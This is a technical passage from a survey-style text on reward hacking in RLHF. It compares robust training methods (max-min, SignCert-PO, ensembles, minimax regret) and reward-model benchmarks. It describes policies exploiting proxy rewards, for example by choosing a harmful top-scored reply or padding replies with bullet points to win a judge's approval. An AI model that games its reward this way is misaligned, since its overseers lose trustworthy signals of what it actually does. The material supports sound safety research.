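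The worst case has a closed form. Standardise the proxy so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $g$ be the policy's average on that scale, so that $g=1$ is a gain of one standard deviation. The true reward, standardised in the same way, is $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary controls only the remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can lower the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. The improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is therefore at least

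$$\rho\, g\;-\;\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

Max-min training over this set maximises exactly this expression. It is positive only while $\chi^2 < g^2/(1-\rho^2)$.

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the policy has gained one standard deviation on the proxy. The guaranteed improvement, in standard deviations of the true reward, is $0.6-0.8\sqrt{\chi^2-1}$. The divergence $\chi^2$ must be at least 1, because a smaller divergence can't produce that gain. The guarantee is 0.6 when the divergence is 1, falls to 0.24 at 1.2, and reaches zero at about 1.56. At a divergence of 2, the true reward may have fallen by 0.2 standard deviations.

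Papers differ on whether to include a factor of one half in this divergence. Liu, Sun and Zheng leave it out, so their divergence is $C-1$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues include it, which makes the limit about 0.78 on their scale. Under either definition, the policy's coverage coefficient can be at most 2.56.

This restriction is severe for long replies. In the earlier 200-token example, small changes to each token raised the coefficient to 190 million. With a correlation of 0.6, a policy that far from its reference would have to gain about 11,000 standard deviations on the proxy before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

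The bound is more useful in the example with 1,000 replies and one harmful one, where the correlation is about 0.99. Always returning the top-scored reply gives a divergence of 999, above its limit of about 300, so the bound gives no guarantee. That reply is the harmful one. Choosing at random among the ten top-scored replies gives a divergence of 99, below its limit of about 210. The bound then guarantees an improvement of at least half a standard deviation, and the actual improvement is about 1.4 standard deviations.

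ORPO's formula is positive for exactly the same policies as the guaranteed improvement, but it can rank them differently. For example, at a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 0.20 for a policy with $g=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, and 0.21 for one with $g=2$ and $\chi^2=5$. ORPO therefore slightly favors the second policy, although the first has the larger guaranteed improvement, 0.6 compared with 0.4.

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared the two methods in five environments: the four that Laidlaw and colleagues used and a small grid world about watering tomatoes. In the RLHF environment, the proxy reward came from a language model with 70 million parameters and the true reward from one with 8 billion. Max-min training had the best worst-case reward, as expected, since it optimises for that. On the true reward, it was competitive with ORPO but not clearly better. For a more independent test, they drew 1,000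 random reward functions at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic environments. Max-min policies had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

A smaller set includes only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and following distance. The adversary's weights then show which features a policy is exploiting. In tests, this version did best when the features were the right ones. When the true reward depended on a feature missing from the proxy, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions, it got worse, while the general version's performance barely changed.

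Of the sets considered here, this one comes closest to being checkable. A developer can ask people to rate a sample of the reference policy's replies and compute the correlation between their ratings and the proxy. If the developer underestimates the correlation, the guarantee is weaker but still holds. But a correlation is an average, so it is a poor measure of rare errors. If the sample doesn't include the harmful reply in the example, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, the penalty disappears, and the optimised policy returns that reply every time.

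In their experiments, Liu, Sun and Zheng trained policies at several correlation values instead of measuring the correlation this way. They kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case reward, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the value. If it is higher than the real correlation, the true reward is outside the set and the guarantee does not apply.

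The set also doesn't constrain rewards in situations that the reference policy never reaches. The adversary can make rewards there arbitrarily low, so the theorem covers only policies that stay within the reference policy's range. Some of the trained policies left that range, which makes their worst case unlimited. Liu, Sun and Zheng excluded those runs from the worst-case figures and reported separately how often they occurred.

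Both methods train a network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the reference policy does. Part of the problem was that the original ORPO trained this network too little. Longer training reduced the visits to unfamiliar situations and improved the worst-case results. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the network detected no such visits, but Liu, Sun and Zheng warn that it may have missed them.

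### Small changes to the reward model's final layer

A developer can also build a set around the reward model itself, without using data or a reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SignCert-PO.

One approach focuses on whether the training algorithm reinforces or suppresses each reply. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of replies. A reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a reply it should suppress, or the reverse.

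A reward model usually turns a reply into a long list of numbers, its features $h$, and the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The uncertainty set contains every reward model whose final-layer weights are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the trained ones. Changing the weights by a distance $\tau$ can change reply $j$'s advantage $A_j$ by at most $\tau$ times the distance between its features and the group's average features $\bar h$. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

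$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

Ono and colleagues call this the certified radius. Training then replaces each advantage with its worst case over the set, $A_j(1-\epsilon/\Delta_j)$.

Suppose two replies have advantages of 2 and 0.5, and both have features at a distance of 10 from the average. Their radii are 0.2 and 0.05. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the adjusted advantages are 1 and −0.5. Training then reinforces the first reply half as strongly as usual and makes the second less likely, even though the reward model scored the second above average.

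Ono and colleagues deliberately give each reply its own adversary, as in the more pessimistic treatment of replies B and C. They show that a single adversary for the whole group adds the same correction whether or not a reply's score is reliable.

They tested the method on summarisation and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, using models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The table gives the percentage of replies that the judge preferred to human-written ones. The judge was a gold reward model or, for the larger models, GPT-4.1 Nano. AdvPO is an earlier method that estimates a confidence region from the reward model's training data and trains against a pessimistic reward within that region.

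| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Standard algorithm | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Supported tokens only | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
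| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest figure in five of the six columns, but its lead is clear only for Pythia 1B and for Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. In the other three, the lead is within the variation between runs, and many of the other methods' figures come from a single run. The row for supported tokens tests Dai and colleagues' method again. That method had the highest figure in one column by a wide margin but scored below the standard algorithm in two others.

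SignCert-PO adds almost no time to each training step, and it helped most when the reward model had few comparisons to learn from. It does not replace the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues cut the penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. They also used the gold reward model to choose every method's settings, which a developer without a gold reward could not do.

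The certified radius shows that a decision would survive a small change to the final layer, not that the decision is right. The true reward lies in the set only if it is a weighted sum of the reward model's own features, with weights close to the trained ones, and nobody has a way to check that. The method sets $\epsilon$ afresh in each batch so that a fixed share of replies, 40% in one experiment, falls below the threshold, however good or bad the reward model is. It does not try to choose $\epsilon$ so that the set contains the true reward.

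The case for the radius is therefore empirical. Replies with a larger radius more often had the same sign under the gold reward model, and they also kept that sign more often when Ono and colleagues perturbed the whole reward model instead of only its final layer. During training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own replies fell towards 50% with the standard algorithm but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO.

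Unlike a set based on correlation, this set limits the error in a completely new reply's score, because the possible error grows only in proportion to the distance between features. But that limit depends on features that the reward model learned from familiar replies. If a harmful reply has nearly the same features as an excellent one, no small change to the final layer can separate them, so the method treats the harmful reply's high score as reliable.

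### Ensembles of reward models

The simplest uncertainty set is a short list of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The developer treats disagreement among the models as a sign that their scores are unreliable. Coste and colleagues (2023) proposed combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of one formula. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the models that give a reply low scores, but who pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The worst-case score for the reply is

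$$-\beta \log \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are the models' scores. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary cannot afford to move and the formula gives the average. When $\beta$ approaches zero, moving is free and the formula gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

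Suppose four of five models give a reply a 1 and the fifth gives it a 0. The average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.2. With $\beta=1$, the formula and the variance rule both give 0.70. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives 0.16 but the variance rule gives −0.2, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate anything finer than the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

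The max-min guarantee does not literally apply here, since the true reward is never identical to one of the five trained models. Taking the lowest score can still help if at least one model does not overrate the reply. Averaging instead needs the models' errors to be unbiased. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, under this condition, a policy trained on the average approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward as the ensemble grows. If the models share an error, the policy still exploits it.

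Reducing reward error matters so much under a KL penalty because the gap between training on the proxy and training on the true reward grows exponentially with the error and with the inverse of the penalty's strength. With $\beta=0.1$, overrating a reply by 1 multiplies its weight in the optimised policy by about 22,000. If 25 reward models have independent errors of that size, their average is typically off by 0.2, and the factor falls to about 7. But if all 25 overrate the reply by 1, the factor stays at 22,000, and the variance between their scores doesn't reveal the error because the models agree.

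Experiments with language models have shown both effects. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimising a policy against one reward model did not improve its score under another trained on the same data. Much of what the policy exploits is therefore specific to one model. Ensembles reduced this problem, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed, presumably because separately pretrained models share fewer errors. However, the paper also found several kinds of reward hacking that no ensemble prevented, because every member made similar errors.

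Later comparisons are less favourable to ensembles. In the table above, the ensemble did worse than the standard algorithm on all four summarisation tests and better on both AlpacaFarm tests. Ono and colleagues used smaller reward models in the ensemble to keep the total size equal, but larger ones did not help the smallest policy either. In Liu, Sun and Zheng's RLHF environment, an ensemble raised true reward only slightly above the reference policy's.

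Every member of an ensemble scores every possible reply, including replies that the reference policy never produces. It takes testing to find out whether the members' disagreement on those replies reflects the size of the error. Hahami and colleagues require calibration for their formula and point out that standard training works against it. Annotators' choices are recorded only as wins or losses, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference can leave the same record.

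Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts rewards where members of an ensemble or a group of annotators disagree. Singha explicitly assumes that the expected reward error is at most some increasing function of that disagreement. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robots, with synthetic annotators whose disagreement the experimenter controlled. With human annotators and language models, a developer can test the assumption only by collecting reliable judgements of replies on which the ensemble agrees, but a disagreement-based method gives no reason to check those replies.

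## What caution costs in performance

A policy that is safe against every reward function in a large uncertainty set may ignore much of the accurate information in the reward model. This over-pessimism gives up true reward to guard against errors that the reward model does not make. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that worst-case planning can produce mediocre performance whatever the true rewards are.

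Part of the loss comes from the choice of objective. Max-min training raises a policy's worst-case value, which is its lowest average reward under any of the possible reward functions. Regan and Boutilier instead limit worst-case regret, the policy's largest shortfall against the best policy for the same reward function. A reward function that makes every reply bad lowers every policy's worst-case value, but it adds little regret because no other policy would have done better.

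### Two replies

Suppose a prompt has two replies, A and B, with learned rewards of 1 and 0. An adversary may shift the scores by 2 in total. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives A.

To minimise the policy's value, the adversary lowers the reward of the likelier reply by 2. If that reply is A, the rewards become −1 and 0, and the policy's value is $-p$. If it is B, the rewards become 1 and −2, and the value is $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$. The guaranteed value is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it is −0.5.

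The policy gives A with probability $p$, and the adversary chooses the change to A's reward that causes more regret. Lowering it by 2 makes B better by 1, for an expected regret of $p$. Raising it by 2 makes A better by 3, for an expected regret of $3(1-p)$. The worst-case regret is lowest when the two are equal, at $p = 0.75$, where it is 0.75.

| Probability of A | Reward if the scores are right | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
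|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Unlike the 50/50 policy, the 75/25 policy uses the fact that A scored higher, and it earns more if that ranking is right. If the true rewards are instead 0 for A and 1 for B, the 75/25 policy earns 0.25 and the 50/50 policy earns 0.5.

The two rules also respond differently to the budget $\delta$, the total shift allowed. Maximising worst-case value means always giving A while the budget is below 1, then switching abruptly to an even split. Minimising worst-case regret means giving A with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{2\delta}$ once the budget exceeds 1. That probability falls gradually as the budget grows, to 62.5% for a budget of 4 and 55% for a budget of 10.

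### From two replies to a language model

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build a training method on this idea. They treat the true reward as a distribution over reward functions because users have different preferences. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the learned reward. This distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. For a given prompt, the distance between two reward functions is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores.

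A policy's average reward depends only on each reply's mean reward, so the set reduces to all lists of scores that differ from the learned ones by at most $\delta$ in total, as in the two-reply example. If the policy can choose its replies to each prompt independently, the problem also splits into a separate one for each prompt.

For a single prompt, let $\pi_i$ be the probability of reply $i$ and $\hat r_i$ its learned score. The worst-case regret is

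$$\delta + \max_i\,(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i$$

The adversary can achieve it by using the whole budget to raise the reward of the reply with the highest $\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i$. Such a reply scores well but has a low probability under the policy. At $p = 0.75$ in the two-reply example, the formula gives $2 - 0.5 - 0.75 = 0.75$.

The best policy then has a "water-filling" form. Every reply except the top-scored one gets probability $\max\{0, \hat r_i - t\}/\delta$, and the top one gets the rest. The threshold $t$ is the lowest that meets two conditions: the amounts by which scores exceed $t$ add up to at most $\delta$, and so do the amounts by which the replies scoring above $t$ fall short of the top score. A larger budget usually lowers the threshold and brings in more replies. With scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, the two rules give these probabilities:

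| Budget | Best worst-case value | Best worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 53%, 43%, 3% |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all replies correctly and is wrong only about the size of the gaps between their rewards, the regret-based policy achieves at least as much true reward as the value-based one. But in that case, always giving the top-scored reply would achieve at least as much as either policy, so neither form of caution is needed.

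The regret criterion can be more dangerous than the value criterion when the top-scored reply is the one the reward model got wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 replies, the reward model gives a harmful reply a score of 1 when its true reward is 0. Suppose nine others score 0.9 and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. With a budget of 1, the set contains the true reward, but the regret-based policy still returns the harmful reply about 99% of the time. The value-based policy divides its probability evenly among the top 46 replies, so it returns the harmful one 2% of the time.

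This happens because the set lets the adversary raise the top reply's reward from 1 to 2, and a policy that spreads its probability would miss most of that increase. If rewards cannot exceed 1, as in the earlier calculation for this example, the adversary cannot do this, and spreading probability over several top-scored replies lowers the maximum regret.

### What survives the approximations

No one can list every reply to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues turn the solution into a bonus added to the reward model's scores. They use this bonus in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which reinforces replies that score above their group's average. The bonus is larger for replies that score well and have a low probability under the current policy, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a few replies. The penalties described earlier instead discourage the policy from moving towards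 replies that were rare under the reference policy.

Deriving this bonus takes several approximations. One replaces the maximum in the regret formula with a smooth average that favours high values, which introduces an error of up to $\tau\log n$, where $\tau$ is a temperature setting and $n$ is the number of possible replies. For the $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens and the paper's temperature of 2, this bound is over 2,000 points, while no method in the experiments raised even the learned reward by more than 3 points.

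The algorithm then estimates this average from 16 sampled replies, weighting each by the inverse of its probability. With that many samples, the paper's error bound for this estimate holds with 95% confidence only if the largest possible weight is at most about 1.35 times the average. This is very unlikely, because the probabilities of whole replies differ by many orders of magnitude. The algorithm also rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 within the group, and adjusts the budget as if all replies were about equally likely.

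A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training cannot optimize its reply to each one independently. Wang and colleagues argue that the single-prompt solution still shows which direction training should push the model.

The exact solution for one prompt still guides the design, and the formula for the gradient of the smoothed objective is exact. However, the guarantee does not carry over to the trained model, because the paper gives no bound on that model's worst-case regret.

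### Peak gold reward

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 500 million parameters, on prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned a reward model with 184 million parameters on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model, after which the two agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. They ran each method with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, as a gain over the initial policy, and the learned reward at the same point.

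| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based, smoothed, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret-based, bonus to one reply | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Supported tokens only | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Value-based (standard robust optimisation) | 0.79 | 2.55 |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. The value-based method did worse than both algorithms that take no precautions against reward error, as we would expect if it were too pessimistic.

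The evidence for the regret criterion itself is weaker. The version that follows the theory most directly gives the whole bonus to one sampled reply, and it did slightly worse than GRPO and PPO. The gain appeared only with smoothing and a budget that grew during training.

The paper describes that budget in two ways. In the main text, it is a base amount, which comes from a pilot comparison of the learned and gold rewards, plus a multiple of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The appendix describes only the multiple of the KL divergence, averaged over 20 updates. Wang and colleagues justify the budget with an inequality that bounds the reward model's average error by the KL divergence plus a term that depends on the unknown true reward. They treat that term as a constant.

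Wang and colleagues chose the multiple (10) and the temperature by trying 20 combinations. They used the gold reward model to tune such settings, as in the tests of SignCert-PO, and they describe no similar search for the rival methods. The reported peaks also depend on the gold reward, since a developer without one would not know when to stop training. When Wang and colleagues used a better reward model, which agreed with the gold one on 95.2% of pairs, the methods' results were much closer together.

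In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in performance with another form of worst-case training, which uses pessimistic estimates of future reward. After training on science questions with noisy rewards, this method averaged 36.2% on seven science and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for PPO. It scored slightly higher than PPO on science (3.6% against 2.8%) but lower on mathematics (60.7% against 63.3%), which was outside the training domain.

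### Minimax regret before language models

Minimising worst-case regret is much older than RLHF. Regan and Boutilier trace the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They first presented their work on planning with uncertain rewards in 2009, when most research on such problems maximised worst-case value.

One experiment compared the two criteria on 20 random planning problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered yes-or-no questions about whether a reward was above some level, and each answer narrowed the uncertainty set. After the same number of questions, the regret-based policies were much closer to the true optimum than the other criterion's policies.

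The procedure also used regret to choose its questions. By asking those that could affect regret most, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about two-thirds of the original uncertainty unresolved. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between servers, its questions covered 12% of the 900 unknown rewards, compared with 68% for a value-based version. A developer who can ask such questions can lose less performance to caution without resolving every doubt about the reward. In these tests, however, the true reward was always inside the set and the user never made a mistake.

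The drawback of minimizing worst-case regret is that it is harder to compute than maximizing worst-case value. For worst-case value, the adversary chooses only the rewards, and linear programming can find the best policy. For worst-case regret, the adversary also chooses a rival policy, so the problem multiplies unknown rewards by an unknown policy. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

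Minimax regret is easier to compute in some cases. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a step-by-step method that is exact when the uncertainties are independent of one another. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) uses the fact that the adversary always compares the chosen policy with one that is best for some reward function in the set. The computation is fast if there are few such policies.

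But the number of these policies grows quickly with the complexity of the reward. In problems with 64 states, there were about 10 when the reward had four adjustable numbers and about 6,100 when it had eight. Finding them took 5 seconds in the first case and 22 hours in the second.

Wang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating a whole reply as a single action. The rival is then always a policy that gives one fixed reply, and their formula identifies that reply. The problem is still large because there are so many possible replies, so they need sampling.

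### When a lower average is worth accepting

Xu and Mannor's earlier paper calculates the whole range of possible trade-offs between expected and worst-case cost. In their example, a manager decides each period whether to replace an ageing machine or keep running it at an uncertain cost. The policy with the lowest expected cost, 16.8, has a worst-case cost of 29.3. The most cautious policy raises the expected cost by about 12%, to 18.8, and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12%, to 25.7. In simulations, the less cautious policies had lower average costs, but the cautious ones did better on measures that penalise large losses heavily.

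Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the bad case occurs and how much harm it does. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the peak score for value-based training was 0.48 points lower than for GRPO. Suppose value-based training prevented a failure that lowers the score by 1,000 points. The trade would be worthwhile if that failure otherwise occurred more than about once in 2,100 replies. The experiment did not measure whether value-based training prevents such failures.

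Reversibility matters because it limits the total loss. If a person reads a poor draft before sending it, they lose a few minutes and the developer gains a new label. For errors like this, even optimism can be reasonable. Hahami and colleagues show that their formula for combining reward models has an opposite, optimistic form that raises the score of an uncertain reply. In the earlier example of five models that disagree about a reply, this form gives 0.86, above their average of 0.80. Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic form to guard against reward hacking. Optimism helps only if someone checks the uncertain replies and corrects the reward model.

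When an agent deletes the only copy of a file, no such correction is possible. Worst-case value is then the better criterion, provided there is a safe alternative. Suppose that, of the two replies, B is now a refusal known to be worth exactly 0, while A may be worth anything from −1 to 3. Maximising worst-case value means always refusing. Minimising worst-case regret still means giving A 75% of the time, because regret counts a missed gain the same as a loss.

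Increasing the possible harm does not fully solve this. If A may be worth anything from −100 to 1, the regret-based policy gives it about 1% of the time. If A is in fact harmful, a system facing 100 such prompts has a 63% chance of giving it at least once.

A developer can also limit caution to the requests that need it. If 1% of requests involve irreversible actions and caution lowers the score on each by 0.48 points, applying it only to those lowers the overall average by about 0.005. To do this, the developer needs to recognise such requests in advance and have an alternative known to be safe. Refusal is not always safe, since refusing to help someone who describes a medical emergency can also do irreversible harm.

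## Benchmark accuracy and what happens in training

A developer can compare reward models by their scores on a public benchmark and use the best one, instead of guarding against an adversary. Malik and colleagues need about 8 minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, far less than it takes to train a policy. The score is useful only if it has predictive validity, meaning that reward models with higher scores lead to better policies. Several groups have tested this since 2024 by optimising policies against many reward models. They found that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results fairly well but was an unreliable predictor of reinforcement learning results.

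### How RewardBench 2 scores a reward model

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In every domain except Ties, a reward model earns a point for scoring the one correct reply above three incorrect ones. The last column of the table gives the results of the reward model with the highest average in the paper.

| Domain | Prompts | What the right reply does | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
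| Factuality | 475 | avoids factual errors | 84.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | reaches the correct answer | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | refuses or complies as it should | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question the user asked | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | gives any one of several correct answers | 81.2% |

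The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in Ties counts nearly five times as much as one in Focus.

Ties needs its own scoring rule because a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. The score combines two tests. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. A reward model that gives "red" a 5, "green" a 4 and "brown" a 1 passes both tests, since the gaps are 3 and 1. If it gives "green" a 2 instead, it still passes the first test but fails the second. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by saying "red" instead of "green" than by saying "green" instead of "brown".

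About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Many earlier benchmarks took their prompts from the tests that developers run on finished language models, so a correlation between benchmark and test scores could come partly from shared prompts. The replies are less natural. In the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues told language models to insert subtle errors into some replies, and reward models seemed to catch these more easily than the errors language models make unprompted, which are the ones that matter in training.

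### Best-of-16 and PPO give different answers

To validate the benchmark, Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 replies to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. For each of 113 reward models, they scored the reply it ranked first for each prompt. Across the 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87.

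They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model. Stronger models got so many of their 16 replies right that the choice of reward model made little difference, and results on the different tests no longer correlated with one another. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a setting where a good reward model can help a lot.

For reinforcement learning, they ran PPO on the same language model with 17 reward models. The table gives averages over nine tests, on which the policy scored 54.1 before training.

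| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same origin, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different origin (Llama 3.1 Instruct) | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

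Among the nine matched reward models, the lowest and highest scorers were almost 19 points apart on the benchmark, but training with them gave similar results, 60.2 and 59.8 respectively. The reward model with the highest benchmark score overall, 72.9, gave the best result with best-of-16, but PPO with the same model reached only 54.5, barely above the starting point.

Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct differ less in origin than it may seem, since both are fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Different training data cannot fully explain the results either, because Malik and colleagues trained a reward model from each on the same comparisons with the same settings. The Llama-based reward model scored higher on the benchmark (69.4 against 60.0), but the policy trained with it scored lower (56.4 against 59.5). They also found that reward models slightly favour replies from the language model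 they are built on, though this does not establish why training went worse.

Over all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, it is about −0.72. The researchers chose these 17 runs to cover particular cases, so neither figure applies to reward models in general. Still, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about any correlation that depends on including some very bad models.

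Four other benchmarks missed the same drop, and their scores for these 17 reward models had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on RewardBench 2. The table gives the PPO result for only the best checkpoint found for each reward model, so a policy that improved and then got worse would appear at its peak.

### Accuracy and regret with a gold reward

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured something closer to regret. They trained ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each reward model as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimised one policy against the learned reward and another against the gold reward, and divided the first policy's gain in gold reward by the second's.

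The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The link may be weaker in practice, because random label flips are simpler errors than the biases real annotators share.

Wen and colleagues also found that, contrary to their expectation, accuracy was not consistently more informative when the test replies came from the policy itself. The correlation for PPO rose from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the margin of error, and for best-of-N it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. One possible reason is that these replies came from the policy before optimisation, while the errors that matter are in the replies it gives after it.

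The quality of the replies mattered more. Accuracy was most informative for PPO when the test compared very good replies with middling ones, and for best-of-N when it compared middling replies with poor ones. This fits the fact that PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the reward model increasingly has to tell good replies from slightly better ones.

Using five replies per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Calibration, which *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking, was almost useless as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.06. Rewording the test prompts weakened the correlation for PPO, and developers rarely know in advance how users will word their requests.

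### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out an assessment of two replies before choosing between them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks, including a version of RewardBench 2. They used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same method. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

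Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the judges' stated reasons. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks the more sympathetic of two replies, but gives that reply's bullet points as the reason. The choice still gets full credit on an accuracy test. In training, a policy can earn reward from such a judge by adding bullet points to an unsympathetic reply.

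They call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct choices for which the judge's reasons do not match a reference explanation. On one of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3, the share was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. When they trained Qwen3-14B only to make the right choice, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40% to 47%. Their own method rewards a judge only when both the choice and the reasons are right. A policy trained with the resulting judge averaged 61.7 on the tests, compared with 59.4 for a policy trained with the judge that was rewarded for choices alone.

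Lai and colleagues also propose a stricter score, the share of cases in which a judge gets both the choice and the reasons right. Across seven judges, this score's correlation with the quality of the resulting policies was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. Most of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published results give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy was a reasonable guide for those six judges but did not reveal RRM-32B's failure, which is the case a developer most needs to know about.

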